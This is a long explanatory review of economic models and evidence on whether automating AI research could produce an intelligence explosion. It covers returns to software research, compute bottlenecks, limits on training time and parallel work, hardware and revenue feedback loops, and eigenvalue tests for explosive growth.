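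Both times could also be too long, because the calculation starts from today's pace of software progress, and full automation would probably come with a large jump in research effort. The growth equation isn't a good guide to the size of that jump, because economists have tested it on growth rates of a few per cent a year.

The model also fails if it runs for long enough. With Chan and colleagues' values, software quality reaches infinity after about 19 months, a finite-time singularity that such equations can produce. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than the economic models imply, because the generation time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

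### Smarter models and more models

A single number for software quality treats one brilliant researcher as equivalent to a sufficient number of mediocre ones. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model separates two kinds of progress:

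- Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is the amount of research output that a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

AI needs both to do more research tasks and to do them more efficiently, because neither improvement can make up for a lack of the other. If AI became extremely efficient at half of the tasks but couldn't do the rest, human researchers would still have to do them. With the value Tadepalli uses for how well some tasks can substitute for others, even unlimited compute would then raise total research output only about sixfold. If AI could instead do almost every task but never became more efficient, the number of artificial researchers would be limited to what existing chips could run, and progress would slow as ideas became harder to find.

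Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r, and both have to exceed 1. The efficiency version is fairly simple. It divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

These are continuous growth rates, so efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. The staff figure comes from headcounts at leading AI companies since late 2022. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight is on how quickly the compute needed to run models at a fixed score has fallen.

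Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. Software accounts for about 46% of this, and more compute for the rest. He then needs to know how much work each increase in the horizon automates. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before, which corresponds to a factor of 1.31 in the formula:

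(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The 0.39 reflects how much the tasks still done by humans slow down the rest. A higher number would mean tasks substitute for one another less easily. With unrounded inputs, Tadepalli gets 3.45, well above 1.

This result is less certain than it looks. METR's suite contains 96 tasks with measured human times, but the factor of 1.31 comes from only the 15 that took people longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can take months. The tasks are also tidier than real research because they have a clear scope and automatic scoring. Including every task longer than one hour lowers the factor to 0.52 and the capability figure to about 1.4, but that is still above 1.

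Because all the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from ranges that span the published evidence. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them, the capability condition in 85% and both in 49%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. That figure depends on the ranges he chose, and the model leaves out experimental compute. The model also never reaches full automation, and it treats AI that surpasses the best people at choosing research directions as merely more efficient.

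The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, the two conditions never held together. In the fifth with the fastest, they held together in 85% of runs. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove only 24%.

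### How the estimates could be wrong

The most serious reason to think r is lower than the estimates is that AI software improved while compute was growing very quickly. Some improvements, such as the transformer, bring large gains only when developers train with a lot of compute. If AI had to improve its software on a fixed stock of chips, it would no longer benefit from discoveries that depend on ever larger training runs.

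These discoveries may account for most of the progress so far. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older model designs with and without individual innovations. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes that depend on scale. The other changes contributed a factor of about 2.6 over eleven years, roughly 9% a year. He includes this rate among his four efficiency estimates but gives it a sixth of the weight. If progress that doesn't depend on scale were the only kind that could continue on fixed hardware, his efficiency figure would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1, and the gains would be far too small to compound.

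Cunningham and colleagues agree that past progress has mostly favoured large scales, but they suggest why this might change. Developers had more compute every year, so they had little incentive to look for methods that make the best use of a small training run. An AI working with fixed compute would have a strong incentive to look for them, as academic researchers with few chips already do to some extent. This is plausible, but it's a guess about what a different search would find, while the 2.6 figure was measured from past progress.

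Davidson raised a similar concern in an older online post. Each new scale of hardware may have made new easy discoveries possible, and these would stop if the hardware stopped growing. His median estimate of r was about 3 before he adjusted it for this effect, well above the 1.2 that he and Houlden later used.

Other omissions suggest that r could be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made outside the initial large training stage, such as better reinforcement learning or better tools for agents. They may also undervalue smarter models, since counting researchers could miss some of what a gain in ability adds to research.

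Measuring research effort introduces errors in both directions. Counting the authors in one area misses contributors from neighbouring areas, and the estimate of r is wrong if their numbers grew faster or more slowly than the number of authors counted. The estimate also depends on which inputs are included. When Tadepalli includes experimental compute in research effort, the growth rate of effort rises from 0.86 to about 1.15, which would lower his efficiency figure to 0.8.

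All this makes it hard to say whether r is above or below 1. The estimates are reasonable evidence that r was near 1 while compute was growing, but much weaker evidence about what it would be if compute stopped growing.

### What one ECI point is worth

All of these calculations concern a future in which AI does most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities, each of which measures the proportional response to a small change:

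(how much software improves with more research effort) × (how much research effort increases with more capable AI) × (how much AI capability increases with better software) > 1

Under full automation with E = kA, doubling software quality doubles research effort, so the last two factors multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. Before full automation, the same improvement in software adds less research effort, so the loop is weaker.

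Cunningham and colleagues set the response of software to research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the amount of experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate the response of capability to software using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

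One ECI point must therefore increase research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI by about 4.5 points, which doubles research effort at roughly 15% a point. That is just enough to double algorithmic efficiency again at the same pace. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

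The observed figure comes from a much rougher comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside Claude Code. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9% a point.

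Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely to be an overestimate. Even if it were accurate, total research effort would rise by less, because the gain measures how much more people get done and research also depends on compute. The true figure for this period was therefore probably below 9%. But 9% is an average, and the most recent ECI points probably added more than the early ones. The reported gain tripled from 4 in March to 12 in October. That increase would meet the threshold if it were accurate, total research effort had also tripled, and the models had gained no more than about seven ECI points in between. However, as METR warned, the October answers are very weak evidence.

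The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold when the whole process of building a model is included. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the observed 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year without a matching rise in the pace of progress, the threshold should be higher.

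Taken at face value, the figures of 15% and 9% mean that the loop would have to be a little less than twice as strong to sustain itself. Ramez Naam claims it would have to be five to ten times stronger. The difference could depend on how much weight to give staff surveys. The same formula would produce Naam's range if the gain over those 16 points was about 1.3 to 1.6 times instead of 4. Such a gain is plausible, since technical workers in a METR survey, who also estimated their own gains, reported 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold figure is therefore close to a best case for the loop in early 2026, and the real shortfall was probably larger than Cunningham and colleagues calculate.

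A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. With the fourfold figure, a 1% gain in software leads to a further 0.56% or so, then another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. As long as companies keep adding people and chips, a loop of this strength could eventually make progress more than twice as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast as before is therefore consistent with a loop that could not sustain itself.

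### Gains that stop compounding

Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could produce a temporary growth spurt by improving only some parts of model training. Suppose training spends half of its compute on one process and half on another, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, overall efficiency would only double. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can't become more than twice as efficient, however many AI researchers work on it.

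Current agents seem to stop finding improvements fairly quickly. In July 2026 METR published a test in which an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. According to interviews with contributors, each 1% improvement made by people costs about $2,500 of labour. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues see this as a sign that spending more on today's agents soon stops helping. It was a single run on one task, and a better model might get much further before levelling off. But the result is a problem for the simplest version of the argument, in which a developer sustains progress by running more copies of the same model.

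Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to test, such as making trained models cheaper to run, and less with new network designs, which take far more. The loop could therefore accelerate while the easily tested improvements last, then fall below the threshold until AI became good at finding the harder-to-test ones too.

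## Limits set by computing power and time

The growth equation's only input is research effort, measured by the number of researchers. But AI researchers also need computing power, because they test most of their ideas by training models. Millions of artificial researchers sharing the same chips would have far more ideas but could run no more experiments. How much faster they would make progress depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

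### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Researchers can partly substitute for computing power by designing experiments more carefully or testing only the most promising ideas. But research effort and computing power would be complements if researchers needed a large training run to test even the best ideas.

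Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. If researchers (L) and experimental compute (K) have equal weight, research effort is

E = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes E = √(L × K).

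Suppose L, K and E all start at 1, and the company adds researchers but no chips. Research effort then rises as follows:

| Number of researchers | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times as many | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 times as many | 2,550 | 100 | 1.9998 |

When σ is 0.5, research effort never quite doubles, however many researchers the company adds.

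### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek balanced staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. They compiled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, with figures on headcount, wages, training compute and chip rental prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. The more strongly companies shifted towards compute in response, the higher σ should be.

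Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. But the baseline counts raw computing power, and an experiment large enough to be informative in 2016 might be far too small to reveal much about the models of 2024. So they also estimated σ using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

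The two versions disagree because compute got cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment of matching size cost more each year. Companies meanwhile spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that they were using compute in place of staff if the price considered is that of compute, which fell. If it is instead the rising price of a frontier-sized experiment, the growing share suggests that companies had to keep paying for experiments because staff could not replace them.

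This disagreement matters a great deal for a software-only explosion, in which AI software improves faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. With the report's r, the returns to research effort, the conditions are:

- *σ above 1.* Progress accelerates without limit if r is above 1, as in the simpler model.
- *σ equal to 1.* The product of r and labour's share of research spending has to exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If that is the right share, r would have to exceed 3, which is near the top of the published ranges.
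- *σ below 1.* Discoveries would have to get easier as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed team of people could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The error would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both results. The assumption of a constant ratio is especially damaging to the second version, because it implies that every company could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year.

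The baseline result is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, their estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, which seems generous because the conclusion depends on whether σ is above or below 1. The lower estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so σ could easily be on either side of 1.

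If σ were just below 1, a fixed supply of chips would rule out endless acceleration but still allow a very large speed-up. For example, if σ were 0.89 and the two inputs had equal weight, 10,000 times as many researchers would raise research effort about 30 times, and adding even more researchers could raise it at most about 270 times.

Compute per researcher also kept rising at companies in this period, whereas full automation would reduce it, so even a perfect estimate from these data might not apply. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to research teams or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

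### Improvements that depend on scale

The case for a compute bottleneck is stronger if small experiments are a poor guide to large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without various improvements from the past decade. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The benefit seemed about the same at every size they tested.

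The transformer was different because its advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with an LSTM, a type of network common in language models before 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly weak level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a stronger one. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352, even for an early version of the transformer. The other improvement that mattered more at larger scales was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which gave a 3.7-fold gain by 2023.

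In the revised version of their paper, these two changes account for a 1,309-fold gain in efficiency out of a total of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 88% of the doublings. (The 6,930-fold total that Tadepalli reports comes from an earlier version.)

This makes it hard to separate better ideas from bigger computers. Researchers invented the transformer in 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing because developers kept training larger models. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same improved design. Their efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. If some of the past decade's software progress came from larger models in this way, that part would stop when the number of chips stopped growing, no matter how many AI researchers a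 company had.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which

capability = T × min(A, T)

where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it any further achieves nothing. They don't claim that this describes real AI. The example shows how software could improve rapidly for a while and then become useless without more hardware.

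The size of the effect is uncertain. The largest transformers in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and an LSTM with better settings might have kept up with them for longer. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves to training runs of at least 10^16 operations, then extended them to runs of about 10^22, so a small error in a curve's slope would greatly change the result at the larger scale. They also did no experiments on training data and left out recent progress in reinforcement learning. Still, the error would have to be large for the transformer's advantage not to depend on scale, since the advantage grew considerably even within the range they tested.

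### Doing more with the same chips

AI researchers might get around a shortage of compute by learning more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second model represents this possibility with a factor, x, that multiplies the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run. If an experiment at one-thousandth of frontier size is as informative as a frontier-sized one, x is 1,000.

A constant x doesn't affect whether progress can accelerate without limit, but AI might raise x by being much better than people at extrapolating from small tests. In the example above with σ at 0.5, a tenfold increase in x would raise the ceiling on research effort from 2 to 20, and research would then run into the new ceiling. To avoid a ceiling altogether, x would have to keep rising along with the number of researchers. But x can't rise forever, because experiments below some size must reveal nothing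 useful about a large model.

The history of language models gives some support to both sides. Researchers could have seen from small tests that the transformer was promising, since it was already about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM, even if they couldn't tell how valuable it would become. But small tests misled them about how large to make a model for a given amount of data. A 2020 formula by Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended too little data, partly because it was derived from small models. Researchers later also found problems with how Kaplan's team had counted parameters and adjusted the training process, which more careful work might have avoided without more compute. An idea that made small models worse and large ones better would be much harder to find from small tests.

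Forethought's researchers point out that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. This lets a company run more experiments if they can stay at a fixed level of capability. But Whitfill and Wu note that the same algorithms let the company train a more capable frontier model on its existing chips. If experiments have to keep up with the frontier, the company can run no more of them than before.

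Some ideas hardly need an experiment. A program that does the same calculation faster needs only a test of its speed and accuracy. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found such improvements and cut the training time of language models by 1%. AI can already do this work well, although the possible gains are limited.

These workarounds make it very unlikely that extra researchers would be useless, as a σ of zero implies. The workarounds could keep a company progressing faster for quite a while, but they give little reason to expect 10,000 times as many researchers to be close to 10,000 times as productive on the same chips.

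### Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite

Research would still take time even with unlimited chips. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, examines what this means for the most extreme forecasts, in which AI reaches infinite capability on a definite date.

Ord starts with the equation that economists commonly use,

dA/dt = kA^r

Ord's r equals 1 + λ − β, while this report's r is λ/β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values can be quite different. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, for example, Ord's r is 1.2 and this report's is 1.4.

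In Ord's equation, growth is exponential when his r is exactly 1. If it is even slightly higher, A reaches infinity in finite time. There is nothing in between, but that is only because the equation uses a power of A. Ord considers a more general equation, dA/dt = f(A), in which progress can depend on A in any way. A small improvement dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all these times gives the time needed to reach infinity:

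t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting value A₀ to infinity

As long as f(A) stays positive, there is a finite-time singularity if this integral is finite. Otherwise there isn't. Three cases show the difference, each starting with A at 2:

- *f(A) = A.* The integral is infinite. Growth is exponential, and A reaches about 109 at time 4.
- *f(A) = A².* The integral is ½, so A reaches infinity at time ½.
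- *f(A) = A·log A.* The integral is infinite, because log(log A) keeps rising forever, although extremely slowly. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), which gives about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2, 1.1 million at time 3 and 27 quadrillion at time 4.

The last case eventually grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. It could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity grew in proportion to the logarithm of A, perhaps because they learned from each other. Ord accepts that this is a narrow case in a smooth equation, but it becomes much more typical once the model includes the time each turn of the improvement loop takes.

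### Why the loop would have to shrink

Smooth equations assume that every improvement immediately helps with the next one. In reality, an AI system usually has to finish its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord therefore also considers growth in separate steps:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Suppose f(A) = A² again, with A starting at 1. Over five loops, A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. A is still finite, whereas the smooth version would have reached infinity by the end of the first loop. If every loop takes the same amount of time, only a finite number can fit into any finite period, so A can never become infinite.

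A singularity is possible only if the generation time, the length of one loop, falls towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many loops to fit into a finite period. The gains must also add up without limit, but they don't have to get bigger. Ray Solomonoff described a process like this in 1985. If computers did all the work of making faster computers, and the first doubling of their speed took two years, the next would take one year, then six months, and so on. The total would be

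2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The table compares three ways in which a loop that initially takes twelve months could get shorter. All times are in months.

| | Halves each time | Halves, but never takes less than a month | Takes 12/n months on the *n*th loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Loop 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Loop 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Loop 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Loop 5 | 0.75 | 1 | 2.4 |
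| Total for 100 loops | Just under 24 | 118.5 | 62 |
| Total for infinitely many loops | 24 | Infinite | Infinite |

The last column has no singularity because the loops, though they keep getting shorter, don't shorten quickly enough. The one-month minimum also prevents a singularity, but growth can still be very fast. If each loop doubled the quality of the software, it would be 32 times as good after two years, and would then improve about 4,000-fold a year. That would easily count as an intelligence explosion as this report defines it.

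Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Some useful loops, such as developing a new way to manufacture chips, take decades, while improving the methods for the initial stage of training takes months. An agent can rewrite its own tools and instructions in seconds, but those are a small part of what makes it capable, so it would soon run out of improvements unless the model itself got better. On this view, progress would speed up as AI shortened the loops, then settle into faster exponential growth once the loops could not get much shorter.

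A rising growth rate therefore does not show that a singularity is coming. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, then 30%, and so on, it would still be finite at every date. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, which would be more informative than growth rates.

### How long training takes

Training runs that last three months or more are hard to reconcile with the fastest forecasts. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month path to a tenfold pace, the last doubling of software quality takes about two weeks. If every improvement required a new three-month run, each run would have to make the software about 64 times as good to match that rate of doubling. Improvements that don't require retraining, such as ways to run a model with less computing power, could make up some of the difference.

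Developers could also use better algorithms to shorten training runs, but any part of the efficiency gain used to save time can't also be used to improve the next model. If training became ten times as efficient, a company could train the same model in about nine days instead of three months, or spend three months training a better one. It could also split the gain and train with about three times as much effective compute in four weeks. The loop depends on better models, so developers can't use all the efficiency gains to save time.

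More chips can process a larger batch of training data or run several experiments side by side, but some steps still have to happen in order. For example, training on one batch can't start until the previous batch has updated the weights. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten these sequences.

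### How many researchers can work at once

Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks coordination limits researchers in a similar way. Extra factories can all make the same robot, but extra researchers only help if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

The standard growth equation allows for some duplicated effort but not for a limit on how many researchers can be useful at once. If λ is 0.5, 10,000 times as many researchers make progress 100 times as fast, and with enough researchers progress could be arbitrarily fast. Trammell considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of changes and tests. If 20 days of a 100-day project consist of steps that have to happen in order, even an unlimited team can finish it only five times as fast.

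The limit can rise as technology improves. A good enough simulator would let the engineers test many changes to the factory at once. Anthropic has developed teams of agents that can work together on a project, and Trammell gives this as an example of what he calls parallelization technology. He distinguishes three possibilities, all of which assume that software improves quickly enough for an explosion in the standard model:

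- The limit rises at least as fast as the research workforce, and the standard model's conclusion holds.
- The limit rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself improves. There is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- The limit rises only fast enough to support exponential growth. Automation may make progress faster, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

So an r above 1 is necessary for an explosion in Trammell's model but not sufficient.

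AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. They can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experimental records. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied, perhaps even more so than human teams. AI could also speed up research by becoming smarter, which doesn't depend on coordinating more workers.

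Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to an explosion, and that the limit on parallel work mainly makes its timing harder to predict. Almost nobody has tried to measure this limit. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and the same amount of time to solve it. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents start to duplicate one another's work, and how much improved coordination tools help.

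## Better chips, more factories and more money

Software research on a fixed stock of chips would eventually run short of computing power, but the actual stock is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. People still do most of the work behind that growth. If AI took over designing chips, building factories and earning the money to pay for them, the supply of computing power would become part of the improvement loop too.

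### Three loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, separate the software loop from two slower ones that run through hardware.

| Loop | What goes in | What comes out | Delay of one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research and engineering | Better algorithms, training data and ways of using trained models | About three months to train a new model, but much less for improvements made after training |
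| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Better chips | Months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to make enough chips |
| Chip production | Physical work by robots, from mining to running factories | More chips | Years to build a new factory |

Nvidia designs AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. With better or more chips, developers can train more capable models and run more copies of them. Those models can then do more chip research or control more robots, which can further improve chips or increase their supply.

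According to Davidson and colleagues, a factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but the first few chips add almost nothing to the world's computing power. The researchers estimated that making as many new chips as already existed would take about a year, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips was doubling roughly every twelve months. The newer seven-month figure suggests a shorter wait, although it counts improvements in chips as well as their number. A developer in a hurry could also reserve the new chips for its largest training run.

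Delays vary a lot within each loop. Nvidia can often send a new design straight to production, but ASML has to build a better printing machine and install it in a factory before the machine can be used. Discoveries in basic materials science can take much longer to have any effect. Davidson and colleagues don't expect the slowest steps to determine the overall speed, because the faster ones would produce better AI, which could then find ways to shorten the slower ones.

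They expect AI to take over software research first, because AI companies can observe their own workflows and generate their own training data, and new algorithms don't require new factories. Chip research would come second because it involves more varied tasks, physical experiments, and know-how that specialists pass on to apprentices. Chip production would come last because it needs almost every kind of physical work, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

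### Whether the slower loops would accelerate

The slower loops may also be the stronger ones. Davidson and colleagues estimate the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 50% for the software loop alone, 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone. Their estimate is 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three. They call these numbers very rough, and they set aside regulation and conflict. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be about 83% for the first two and 97% for all three. Their combined estimates are lower, which makes sense if one mistaken assumption could affect every loop.

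The case for chip technology is that each doubling of research inputs has historically led to about five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys. This is an *r* of 5, well above the usual estimates for software. It is compatible with evidence that chip research needs ever more researchers, because chips have improved much faster than research effort has grown.

However, those inputs include laboratories and equipment, and AI would directly supply only the thinking. If thinking and equipment can replace each other moderately well (a σ of 1), the relevant figure is 5 multiplied by thinking's share of research spending, so that share would have to exceed a fifth for chip progress to accelerate. Davidson and colleagues accept that counting only thinking lowers the figure but still expect it to be above 1. It could easily be below 1 if chip researchers can do little without more physical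 experiments.

If robots could build everything a chip factory needs, including more robots, production would grow exponentially at a steady rate, because twice as many robots could build twice as much. If they also improved the design of robots even slightly, growth would speed up. Shortages of raw materials could slow it down, although innovation has historically more than made up for them.

A loop can accelerate and still remain slow for a long time. If robots and factories took two years to double in number, production would grow by 41% a year, far less than computing capacity, which now grows 3.3-fold a year. AI would have to shorten that doubling time a great deal before self-building factories outpaced the growth that people and money already achieve.

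The hardware loops could also restart the software loop after it had stalled. Some discoveries, such as the transformer, help much more at larger scales, so a new generation of chips could allow software improvements that would have been useless on the old ones.

### Money as part of the loop

More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for the computing power and data to make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop is already operating at individual companies. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but most of the money these companies spend still comes from investors. The loop therefore depends heavily on investors' expectations. Investors may pay for a data centre years before the models can earn back its cost, or stop paying while the models are still improving.

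There is much less evidence that AI is making the whole economy richer. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ivan Yotzov and others, which covered more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

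Economists disagree widely about how much AI will increase economic growth. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to American output over ten years with claims that it could push world growth above 30% a year. In their own simulation, GATE, AI produces a surge in growth more easily than they expected, and much larger investments in AI become worthwhile. If Acemoglu is right, growth in the wider economy would pay for hardly any extra chips. The survey fits his view better so far, but it covers a period when AI could do far fewer jobs than GATE eventually allows.

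The whole economy matters because no company can grow faster than it for long. A company that spent 0.1% of world output and tripled its spending every year would need all of that output in a little over six years. Basil Halperin, one of Cunningham's co-authors, calls this running out of GDP.

### How much money each improvement has to bring in

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that includes the economic loop. In this version, chips that a company buys with its AI earnings no longer count as an outside input. They leave it to future work to estimate the condition, but the figures from their simpler calculation allow a rough attempt. Leaving out data and keeping their assumption that research effort and software grow at the same rate, the condition becomes

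L + 6.5y + 6.5ys > 1

- L is the strength of the loop through software alone.
- y is the proportional increase in money for computing power that comes from one more ECI point.
- s is the share of research spending that goes on computing power and not on salaries.

As before, 6.5 is the gain in ECI points when training compute grows by a factor of *e*. The term 6.5y represents larger training runs, and 6.5ys represents the extra experiments and AI researchers that the money also buys.

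The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported implies an L of about 0.56. If salaries are a third of spending, then s is two-thirds and y must exceed about 4%. With an L of only 0.2, the optimistic end of Naam's range, y must exceed about 7%.

Claude took more than a year to gain the 16 ECI points between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. At that pace, revenue that triples every year grows by at least 7% per point. On these numbers, money would be enough to make the whole loop self-sustaining in the first case, and about enough in the second.

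The true value of y is probably lower than 7%. Some of the revenue growth comes from customers adopting existing AI, and would have happened without better models. The condition also assumes that twice as much money buys computing power twice as fast, but a shortage of chips would turn some of the extra spending into higher prices. Even a loop that met the condition would have to wait for factories and data centres to be built.

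### Putting the loops together

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine these loops in one model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Research in each sector can make research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

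The test uses a table of numbers called a feedback matrix. Here is a made-up example with two sectors:

| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software improvement | +0.9% | +0.4% |
| Speed of chip improvement | +0.2% | +0.7% |

Neither sector could accelerate by itself, because 0.9 and 0.7 are both below 1, but together they can. Suppose software gets 2% better and chips get 1% better. Software then improves 2 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2% faster, and chips improve 2 × 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.1% faster. In each sector, the speed of improvement has risen by a larger percentage than the technology has improved, so both growth rates go up.

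The matrix has multiplied this particular mix of improvements, 2% and 1%, by exactly 1.1. A number that multiplies a mix without changing its proportions is called an eigenvalue. The eigenvalues, x, are the solutions of

(0.9 − x)(0.7 − x) − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0

which are 1.1 and 0.5. Growth is explosive if the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. If better software helped chip research less, with an effect of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the largest eigenvalue would be about 0.97 and growth would gradually fade. The economic loop adds more rows and columns to the matrix, for stocks such as training compute and data, but the test is the same.

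Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reached a finite-time singularity within six years.

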